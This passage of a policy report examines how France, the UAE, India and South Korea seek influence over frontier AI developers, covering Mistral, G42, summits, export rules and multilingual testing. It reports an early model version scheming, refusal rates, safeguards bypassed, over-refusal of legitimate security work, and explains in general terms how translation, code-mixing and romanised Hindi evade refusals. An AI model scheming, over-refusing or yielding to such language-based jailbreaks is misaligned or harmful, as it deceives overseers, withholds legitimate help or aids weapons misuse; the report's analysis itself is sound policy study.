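The conflict continued after the negotiations ended. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European chief executives in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. According to Lexis+, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, had already crossed the systemic-risk threshold, and on the arithmetic above Large 4 has probably crossed it too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that EU governments have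 urged the Commission to update the threshold because so many models are about to pass it. There is a sound technical case for updating it, since 10^25 operations no longer distinguishes the most dangerous models. Raising it would also spare Mistral the stricter duties, so France has an interest in a higher threshold whatever the technical merits.

### Mistral's own safety practices

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, where Mistral is based. Such a framework sets out which abilities a developer would consider too dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Mistral missed the deadline. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Three were from other middle powers (Cohere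 in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates), but Mistral was still not among the twelve.

Mistral also publishes little documentation. The European Open Source AI Index, which checks what "open" developers publish, found the weights of Mistral Large 3 but no training code and no information about the training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes its statement that it does not communicate about its training datasets. Stanford's wider Foundation Model Transparency Index, which includes that assessment, gave Mistral 18 points out of 100, down from 55 the year before. Outsiders can use the published weights to examine a model in ways that no closed developer permits, but they learn much less from them about what the company tested before release.

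Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests from three public sets of harmful prompts, the highest figure it measured for any open model. Kimi K3 scored 94 per cent on the same measure, yet still attempted attacks in the joint British and American test. A high score on prompts that every developer has seen is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse when somebody tries harder to misuse it. Anyone who downloads open weights can also train the refusals away.

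American developers publish much more than Mistral. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, ran to about 120 pages and covered biological weapons, sabotage and deception, including tests by outside organisations. Anthropic published the advice of one of these, Apollo Research, not to release an early version because it schemed too readily. Mistral did not commission the most prominent outside test of its own models. In the same month, the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which handle images as well as text, were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce material sexually exploiting children. Enkrypt sells safety tools, so it gains from alarming results, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to that incentive.

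Mistral handled Large 4 more carefully. It held back the weights for about three weeks while security specialists, selected partners and "state authorities" tested a version with reduced moderation and stronger cyber abilities. This was pre-deployment testing of the weights, but the public could already use the model through Mistral's own service. Mistral's announcement did not name any of the authorities.

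However, Mistral has little commercial reason to press its American rivals to make their models refuse more requests, because it wins customers by offering models that refuse fewer. It tells security teams that closed models refuse legitimate work, and it has a point. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its breach in July because Anthropic's models had refused much of the work.

### INESIA, a safety institute without a staff of its own

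France announced its safety institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is a network of existing public bodies with no legal status of its own. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national metrology laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer it. The directorate's job is to promote French industry, so the conflict seen in 2023 also exists within the institute's management.

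The government asked INESIA to analyse risks to national security, support regulators and evaluate the reliability of AI models. It announced no separate budget or headcount for this work. INESIA's members have expertise, and in July 2025 France joined other countries' institutes in an exercise on testing AI agents. The exercise aimed mainly to improve testing methods and used models that had already been released.

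No public evidence shows that INESIA has tested an American or Chinese frontier model before its release. It may have been among the authorities that tried Large 4, which would be useful practice. If so, having Mistral gave France early access to a model well behind the ones its government most needs to understand.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the third AI summit, with India as co-chair, on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. The first, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. In France, safety fell under trust, one of five themes. The others were public-interest AI, jobs, innovation and global governance. Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI, most of it private and much of it foreign.

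About sixty countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text did too little to address national security and was vague about global governance. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

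France was only partly responsible for the summit's shift away from safety. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day. No host could have got new safety commitments from his administration. But France had chosen the summit's name and themes well before the American election, when it also had Mistral to promote and investors to attract.

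### What foreign developers changed

The Paris summit coincided with one real change in safety practices. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, by or around the deadline they had accepted in Seoul. If France's role as host made them hurry, it had a small influence on safety. But Britain and South Korea had obtained the promise to publish without offering frontier models of their own, and Mistral was one of the companies that failed to keep it.

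No other change by an American or Chinese developer can be traced to France having Mistral. France now has a capable model that the US government cannot switch off, which has some value for routine work in ministries and hospitals. But it got access to Mythos on the same terms as Belgium, and lost access to Fable on the same evening Belgium did. The early information it has received came from Mistral and was about Mistral's own model, and France has no veto over any developer's models.

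France would find it difficult to use Large 4 as leverage, because an American developer would know that France's alternative scored less than half as high on the main independent index. Regulation looks more promising because Mistral is based in France, but the European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so even an order to Mistral to change its safety practices would have to come from the Commission.

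## The United Arab Emirates: its own models, American chips and shares in American labs

The United Arab Emirates trains national models, as France does, but it has relied more on hosting computing power for American companies and buying shares in them. Being a host or shareholder might give it influence over a frontier developer even if its own models posed no competitive threat.

The Emirates invests heavily in AI, but exactly how much is unclear. Joshi cites reports that it has invested $148 billion at home and abroad since the start of 2024. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, an analysis of how far Gulf states depend on foreign technology, puts AI and digital investment by all the world's sovereign investors at $66 billion in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state funds. The $66 billion may leave out some Emirati companies, but the $148 billion probably includes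 a lot of money that the Emirates has promised but not yet spent.

### Falcon and K2

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), founded in 2019, makes the K2 models. G42, an AI and cloud computing conglomerate, helped launch K2 Think and builds most of the country's AI data centres. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser and the president's brother.

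Falcon 180B was among the largest open-weight models in the world when the institute released it in September 2023. It has 180 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Falcon 180B needed about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, or about 4 per cent of California's frontier threshold. The institute then turned to smaller models that cost less to run. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has only 7 billion parameters, and the institute reported that it scored 88 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. That is a high score for a model of its size, but contest mathematics tests only a narrow range of abilities.

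MBZUAI and G42 launched K2 Think in September 2025 and claimed that the 32-billion-parameter model matched much larger ones at mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had appeared in its training data, and that it had help from a second model while the models it was compared with had none. K2 Think was built on Qwen, an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. For K2 Think V2, released in January 2026 with 70 billion parameters, MBZUAI trained the underlying model itself. V2 therefore doesn't depend on Alibaba, but China's Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters.

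The Emirates has access to more chips than one would guess from these models. In November 2025 the US government licensed the sale of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, about nine times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Under the assumptions behind the estimate of 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations for Large 4, 35,000 of these chips could perform 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations in two months. G42 could therefore train a model around California's threshold if it had all the chips and used them for nothing else.

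But G42 is building computing capacity mainly for others. American customers will use and resell it, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. The UAE is also short of skilled people. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI workforce studied in the country, while the equivalent figure for the United States is nearly 70 per cent, so most of the UAE's engineers could leave.

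### Five gigawatts, of which 200 megawatts exist

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. Just Security estimates that a data centre of about 100 megawatts holds 35,000 Blackwell chips. At that rate, the whole campus would hold about 1.75 million. G42 agreed to build the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

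The campus is still far from that size. In December 2026 Khazna, G42's data-centre company, announced that it had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. It was about to test their power, cooling and equipment before putting them into service. OpenAI's commitment has also become less clear. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that the company has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites and that the campus has dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI told them it was making good progress in the Emirates.

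The war with Iran has made the campus riskier. Drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and Iran has threatened the campus itself.

### What Washington allowed and what it got

The Emirates first tried to buy technology from both the United States and China, and Huawei supplied G42 with servers. In 2023 the Biden administration put the country under export restrictions because of its ties to Chinese technology companies. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Huawei hardware (Fortune, 2023).

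In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on its board. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. According to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal.

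The campus agreement of 2025 planned for sales of up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, but each sale still needed an American licence. The Commerce Department granted the first large licence, for the 35,000 chips, six months later, with what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security reports that the department did so only after pressing the Emirates to keep its promises to invest in America. By February 2026 G42 was also building a monitoring system, to American specifications, that would let US officials check who was using its clusters. Jacob Helberg, the under-secretary of state for economic affairs, described the system to Congress as "unprecedented".

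The largest American concession came in July 2026, nine days after Fable returned to foreign customers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the Emirates into a group of favoured countries and let Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 buy advanced chips without a licence. Just Security calls this "near-unfettered access" and warns that the rule ended earlier limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs.

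Under the rule, other Emirati companies still need a licence unless Washington approves them individually. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department acts. To keep it, the two companies must become American companies by then or apply again. TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

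The two sides therefore have very different powers to cut each other off. Washington can block new chips without touching those already in Abu Dhabi, and it showed in June that it can also withdraw a hosted model overnight. OpenAI can take its work elsewhere. The Emirates controls the land and the electricity, so it could close the campus, but that would shut down its own investment. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal only 2 per cent of the ten gigawatts planned for Stargate's American sites. If G42, the campus's landlord, becomes an American company, it will also be subject to American law.

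American conditions have allowed some use of Chinese technology. MBZUAI built the first K2 Think on Qwen more than a year after the Microsoft deal, and *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* finds no sign that any contract prevented it. Washington mainly wanted to keep Chinese hardware out of G42's data centres and Chinese users away from its chips.

### What the shares are worth

MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund set up in 2024 to invest in AI, has bought into three of the four American frontier developers. It joined funding rounds for OpenAI in October 2024 and Elon Musk's xAI two months later. In February 2026 it was one of seven lead investors when Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Several dozen investors shared the stake of about 8 per cent sold in that round, so MGX probably bought no more than a few per cent of Anthropic.

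Even with full voting rights, a stake of that size would not control Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of shares. The founders and employees together can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI. An investor might still have a private right to information or direct access to the chief executive, but none of these companies has to change a safety test because a minority shareholder asks.

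MGX has obtained a formal say elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Oracle, Silver Lake, MGX Weigh 45% TikTok Stake, Board Seats* (2025) reported that in September 2025 it was in talks to buy about 15 per cent of TikTok's American business, possibly with a board seat. It got the stake and the seat when the deal closed in January 2026. The Trump administration had encouraged MGX to take part, so Washington was happy for it to have this influence.

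American officials have sometimes regarded much smaller Emirati holdings as a problem. G42 is the biggest customer of Cerebras, a Californian chipmaker, and paid $40 million for 1 per cent of it in 2021. According to Semafor (2025), those ties delayed Cerebras's stock-market listing, and by December 2025 G42 no longer appeared among its investors.

An investor can also try to get its way by withholding money from the next funding round. Dario Amodei acknowledged this risk in a memo to Anthropic's staff, which *Wired* published in July 2025. He said that the company would seek money from the Gulf, although the hope of further investment could give such investors "soft power". He planned to accept purely financial investment and refuse any further demands. That would have been difficult for a company short of cash, but Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz.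 MGX's newest fund, one of the largest ever raised for AI, has $49 billion for the entire industry.

Singapore's state investor GIC jointly led the same February round and later helped lead another that valued Anthropic at $965 billion, as MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reports. Yet neither Singapore nor the Emirates is among the countries named as receiving Mythos in June. The two South Korean chipmakers that own Anthropic shares did receive it, but the AI industry also badly needs their chips. Nothing suggests that GIC's money changed how Anthropic tests or releases its models.

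### Where G42's safety commitments came from

Like Mistral, both G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. G42 published its framework in February 2025, but METR's count that December included nothing from the institute. G42's framework covers two dangers, help with biological weapons and with cyber-attacks, and calls for stronger safeguards as a model approaches set levels of ability in either.

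The models have a weaker record. The security company Adversa AI reported that it got past K2 Think's safeguards within hours of the model's launch. In July 2026, G42 joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group started by its chip supplier Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

G42's safety framework grew out of an international summit rather than an American licence, but the company changed its security practices to keep buying American technology. It replaced its Huawei equipment, accepted Microsoft's audits and opened its clusters to American monitoring. Security is part of a developer's safety practices, so this is a clear case of the US government changing an Emirati developer's practices.

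### Is the landlord hard to ignore?

Amodei made the best argument that hosting gives a country leverage, although he meant it as a warning. In the same memo, he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because authoritarian governments could use them to gain leverage over democracies. A developer that trained its next model in Abu Dhabi could not easily move that work if its hosts made demands. Chatham House thinks energy may be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030 and may give middle powers more leverage than any other ingredient. The Emirates has cheap energy and the money to build quickly. Joshi concludes that it has already increased its bargaining power by hosting American supercomputers and investing in American companies.

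In three years the Emirates persuaded Washington to move it from export restrictions to a favoured group that includes many of America's closest allies. The July rule mentions its investments in the United States and its help in the war with Iran. Samuel Hammond, an American policy analyst, told The National (2026) that the country had become a "test case" for exporting chips in enormous quantities under tight security.

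It is hard to say how much of this is due to the campus, because the Emirates had other ways to win favour. The partisan report *American National Security for Sale*, by Senate Banking Democrats, emphasises the half-billion dollars that Emirati investors put into the Trump family's cryptocurrency company four days before the inauguration. Helberg has denied that the investment bought access to chips, and TNW notes that no investigation has found improper conduct.

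The Emirates used its bargaining power to get chips. No frontier developer is known to have changed a test, a safeguard or a release at its request, or to have given it early warning of a model's risks. Joshi credits the Emirates with "reliable access to frontier capacities" in a paper dated 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos and Fable. The department made no exception for the Emirates, despite the campus and its shares in American labs.

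It is too early to dismiss hosting as a source of influence. The campus was not running in June, and Anthropic was not one of its announced tenants. A fairer test would come if OpenAI depended on Abu Dhabi for a large part of its computing power. For now, the Emirates has more to lose than its tenants, because it pays for the buildings before the tenants arrive. Winston Ma, an AI investor quoted by Fattah and colleagues, warns that without long-term commitments from Western companies such projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers". Saudi Arabia is competing for the same customers, so a developer that disliked Emirati terms could take its business there.

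The UAE would also have to want influence over safety more than it wants chips. Its stated aims are to reduce its reliance on oil and secure its supply of technology. G42's approval is due to expire in April 2027, and the UAE will probably use its leverage to get that renewed before it asks OpenAI for anything related to testing. Even then, it might not ask for stricter safeguards, since a government with influence over a developer could equally use that influence to get restrictions on surveillance removed.

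## India: national-language models and a very large market

India can offer American developers users, whereas the Emirates could offer them money and electricity. In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. India also funds national models, mainly for people whom ChatGPT serves badly.

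### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years. The money has to cover computing power, models, datasets, training courses, start-ups and safety research. Since a single large cluster of chips costs three to five billion dollars, the mission could not match a frontier developer's hardware even if it spent its whole budget on chips.

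India's main tool is cheap compute. The government pays part of the bill when researchers and start-ups rent chips from Indian cloud companies. By early 2026, about 38,000 chips were available at around ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar. The government then announced 20,000 more, and *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a target of 100,000 by the end of the year. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, so India has the same weakness as France.

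India is also due to get a supercomputer with Emirati backing. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), G42 and MBZUAI are working with the American chipmaker Cerebras and an Indian state computing centre on an 8-exaflop machine (8 × 10^18 operations a second) for universities, start-ups and government. The 3,800-chip cluster that Mistral used to train Large 4 has about 9.5 exaflops, so the Indian machine would be slightly smaller, if Cerebras counts operations in the same way. The Asia Group estimates the cost in the billions of dollars, which looks high for a machine of that size.

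### Sarvam and BharatGen

The mission chose twelve organisations to build models. The best known is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that received access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips. In February 2026 it launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the larger of which handles 22 Indian languages. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, launched a 17-billion-parameter model at the same time.

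Sarvam trained its larger model on 12 trillion tokens. The model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for each token, a common design that saves computing power. At six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of California's frontier threshold. Training Falcon 180B in 2023 took five times as many operations as Sarvam's model, and training Mistral's Large 4 probably took more than ten times as many.

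Test results also show the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, Sarvam reported a score of 45 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5, released three months earlier, had scored about 81 per cent.

India would have to spend far more just to stop this gap from growing, because Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Building models for Indian languages is a more affordable goal, and American developers had neglected it. A system designed around English splits a Hindi or Tamil word into many more tokens than an English word, so the same question costs more and takes longer to answer. A smaller model designed for Indian scripts can avoid much of that cost, which matters to a state government that wants to answer millions of farmers' questions.

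Some Indian analysts doubt that national models are the best use of the money. Konark Bhandari, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, prefers "strategic leverage" to a "sovereignty moonshot", and suggests that India become indispensable in work such as packaging and testing processors. This is Chatham House's strategy of specialising, and it is a better route to influence over OpenAI than building a model that works well in Marathi, though such a model may be useful to people in Maharashtra.

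### What thirteen developers promised in New Delhi

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. On 19 February the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges that thirteen developers signed. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Canada's Cohere, and four Indian organisations, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket.

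Under the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills. The statistics are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework* (Kumar, 2026) says companies may publish them directly or through international collaborations. The commitment required little of two of the most important signatories, because Anthropic had been publishing data on the use of Claude since February 2025 and OpenAI had released a large study of ChatGPT's users that September.

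In the second commitment, companies agreed to work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultures. According to the government's description, reported in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), companies can choose their own tools and methods. The description mentions no minimum number of languages, no pass mark and no duty to hold back a model that does badly.

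Neither commitment covers biological weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control over AI systems, whereas the 2024 Seoul commitments were about severe risks of that kind. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that people had discussed such risks urgently in the corridors but the risks "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

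The declaration that governments endorsed also gave less attention to safety. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul declaration and six in the Paris statement. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the word "safety". A working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared library of testing tools for developing countries, but the organisers renamed it the Trusted AI Commons. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) suggests that outside pressure softened parts of the declaration.

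In return, India got about ninety signatures, including those of China, the United States and Britain. The United States and Britain had refused to sign in Paris. Leaving out safety probably made it easier for the United States to sign, since its delegation came to New Delhi to reject global governance of AI. But the omission cannot explain why Britain signed, since Britain had found the Paris text too weak on national security.

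Nobody has published a check on whether the companies are keeping their promises. The usage data is not due until the Geneva summit. Companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which developers describe their own practices. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language commitment as a real advance but fear it could become box-checking. They want testers independent of the companies and regular publication of the detailed results. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, told Nolan that getting any commitments at all was a good sign.

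### Why languages matter for severe risks

The language commitment could reduce severe risks more than its wording suggests. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can translate the request into a language in which the model has had little such training, then translate the answer back. Mixing two languages in one sentence can also get past a filter, as can writing Hindi in Latin letters, which millions of Indians do every day in text messages. Because the attacker need not be Indian or speak the language, weak safeguards in Telugu also endanger people in other countries.

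*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, makes this case. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It describes a joint test, led by Singapore's safety institute, that put more than 6,000 prompts to models in ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. The testers also used AI systems to grade the answers, and these graders disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. A company that relies on automatic grading could therefore wrongly believe that its model is safe in Telugu.

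The Forum cites the New Delhi commitments as recognition of this gap and calls for tests of weapons and hacking risks in more languages. This is the only known link between the commitments and severe risks. It is weak because the Forum names no member that has added a test in response to the commitments, and researchers had been writing about the problem since at least 2023.

Multilingual testing has large gaps. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 collections of tests covering 219 languages. Researchers typically test the ten best-resourced languages on 14 kinds of task, but most of the 160 least-resourced on only one to three. Safety tests are scarce in all languages and almost absent for the least-resourced. Fifty-six per cent of the test material was translated from English. Hindi is among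 the best-covered languages in the study, so India's gaps are mainly in its smaller languages. The study was in circulation by April 2026, so it is a useful baseline for the signatories but too early to assess them.

Outsiders have started to build the missing tests. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) is a free set of six, including tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests in Indian languages, resists jailbreaks spread over several messages, and shows bias between Indian social groups. It is built on software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

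### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, a day before France announced INESIA. Like INESIA, it is a coordinating hub with little staff of its own, and it relies on universities and technical institutes to do the work. The mission's safety projects include detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making trained models forget particular information. These are reasonable subjects that fit the government's interest in harms Indians already suffer, but none of them requires access to an unreleased frontier model.

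No frontier developer is publicly known to have given the institute such access. India is also not on the Frontier Model Forum's list of countries that took part in the Singapore-led test, although Kenya is, and more than 80 million people speak Telugu, nearly all of them in India. The institute was only a few months old at the time, which may fully explain India's absence.

A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons in Telugu needs people who know both biology and Telugu, and the Forum says that such people are scarce. It considers national safety institutes well placed to bring them together and provide secure facilities. India could therefore offer developers something that most countries cannot in exchange for early access. The engineers who collected Sarvam's and BharatGen's training data might help, which is the best argument that India's national models could give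 it some influence over safety. So far nobody has reported such an exchange.

### A hundred million users

In February 2026, India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users, roughly one in nine worldwide. Anthropic, which opened an office in Bengaluru that month, called India its second-largest market and said it accounted for about 6 per cent of Claude use.

The Indian market has already changed what OpenAI tests. In November 2025 the company published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, written with 261 Indian experts, and pointed out that India was ChatGPT's second-largest market. IndQA came three months before the New Delhi commitments, and before Sarvam had a large model that could compete with OpenAI's. Rivalry with Google for Indian customers is enough to explain it. In February 2026 Anthropic followed with tests developed alongside Indian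 organisations, including Digital Green, which advises farmers, and Adalat AI, which works with courts. Both companies' tests measure whether a model is useful and accurate in India, and only indirectly whether it is dangerous.

The government has tried to use its power over the market more directly. In February 2024, Google's Gemini angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a junior minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. On 1 March, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. As written, this gave the ministry a veto over releases in India. Start-ups and investors protested, and the minister said the advisory was meant only for large platforms. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for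 warning labels and no longer required permission.

Google restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election during those two weeks. But it had already announced similar limits for the American election in December 2023, so it would probably have done the same in India without the advisory. No company is known to have delayed a model because of the advisory. In January 2026, an Indian order led X to remove material made with Grok, but the harm had already occurred and other governments were making similar demands.

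India can still credibly threaten to shut a company out. In June 2020 it banned TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users. India doesn't need a national model to threaten a single American developer this way, because Indians who lost ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day. It would need a fallback only in a dispute with all the American developers or with the American government.

But India has less leverage over AI companies than one might expect from its number of users. OpenAI gave Indians a free year of its cheapest paid plan from November 2025, and Google offered free Gemini subscriptions to customers of Jio, India's largest mobile network. Companies that give their products away want future customers and would lose little revenue at first if India shut them out. Stanford FSI warns that a country may be able to use such leverage only once, because suppliers will then reduce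 their dependence on that country. A ban would also hurt Indian companies. Infosys is building services on Claude, and Tata has signed up OpenAI as the first customer of its new data-centre business.

At the summit India also joined Pax Silica, and in an accompanying agreement it and the United States pledged to favour growth over restriction when they regulate AI, The Asia Group reports. In June the Commerce Department cut India off from Mythos and Fable along with everyone else, so the pledge had not given it secure access. India still has no law requiring developers to test models before release, and Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty in any jurisdiction they mapped outside the EU.

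### Safety as India defines it

Indian officials would object that all this judges them by somebody else's idea of safety. Vaishnaw told the summit that AI governance should balance innovation with equity. On this view, an AI system that works well in English and badly in Bhojpuri is unsafe for people who speak Bhojpuri, and a country shut out of the technology is also harmed. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A company that translates an American health test into an Indian language may never find out whether its model gives sound advice about tuberculosis. Bad medical advice can kill people now, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic has not happened.

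The argument is a good reason to widen the list of risks, but not to drop severe ones from it. A pandemic would reach the country too, and India's hospitals would have less spare capacity than those of richer countries.

India has done better by its own standard than by the standard of severe risks. Indians have cheap or free access to leading models, Sarvam and BharatGen offer alternatives in languages that American companies had neglected, and two frontier developers have begun testing their models on Indian questions. But most of that came from competition for customers, and no signatory has yet shown that its models have become safer in an Indian language because of New Delhi.

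Progress on access could even make the severe risks worse. Better training data in Telugu makes a model more helpful to a farmer in Telangana, but also to anyone who uses Telugu to get around its safeguards. To avoid this, developers would have to improve their models' refusals in each language as fast as they improve the answers. The New Delhi commitments, as the government described them, do not include this requirement.

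## South Korea: a national model contest and a hold on memory chips

South Korea pays for national models, as France and India do. Two of its companies, SK hynix and Samsung, also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which every AI developer needs because the leading AI chips do not work without it. The memory business grew up separately from the government's AI programme, so we can compare what the models and the memory have each brought the country.

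### Five teams, then three

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025, aiming to build models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, and planned to eliminate them in rounds until two were left. The state would help with chips, data and engineering costs.

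Finejin's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* reports that the project's rules required each team to design and pre-train its model in Korea. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. This ruled out adapting a foreign open-weight model, but it was less clear whether a team could reuse a foreign component. Naver had used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to turn images into numbers the rest of its model could process. The company argued that an encoder was a standard part and that it had built the core of the model itself. A rival developer also accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, but apologised after Upstage opened its training records.

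In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver for lack of originality and also eliminated NC AI, although people had expected only one team to go (The Asia Business Daily, *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria*, 2026). The ministry then held an open call for a replacement and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up.

The originality rule has some merit if the aim is to build expertise, because engineers learn more from training a model than from adapting one. But it does little to protect against a cut-off by foreign suppliers. Alibaba cannot withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and the rule does not cover chips, for which all the teams depend on Nvidia. The rule also removed from the contest the only South Korean company on METR's list of developers with published safety frameworks.

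The second round, in August, was also contentious. Motif's model scored highest on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 47 points compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. Yet Motif came last overall. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the company objected and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' opinions and 25 for users' opinions. According to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, only 4 points separated first from last on benchmarks, compared with 5 on users' opinions, so a clear technical lead counted for little. The ministry said that Motif's technology was world-class but its model was less usable.

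Safety was not one of the three headings, though the experts may have considered it. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August, but none before release. The government could have made early testing a condition of its support for the contestants. That would have given the institute practice on unreleased models without having to persuade an American company to share one.

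### How far behind the teams are

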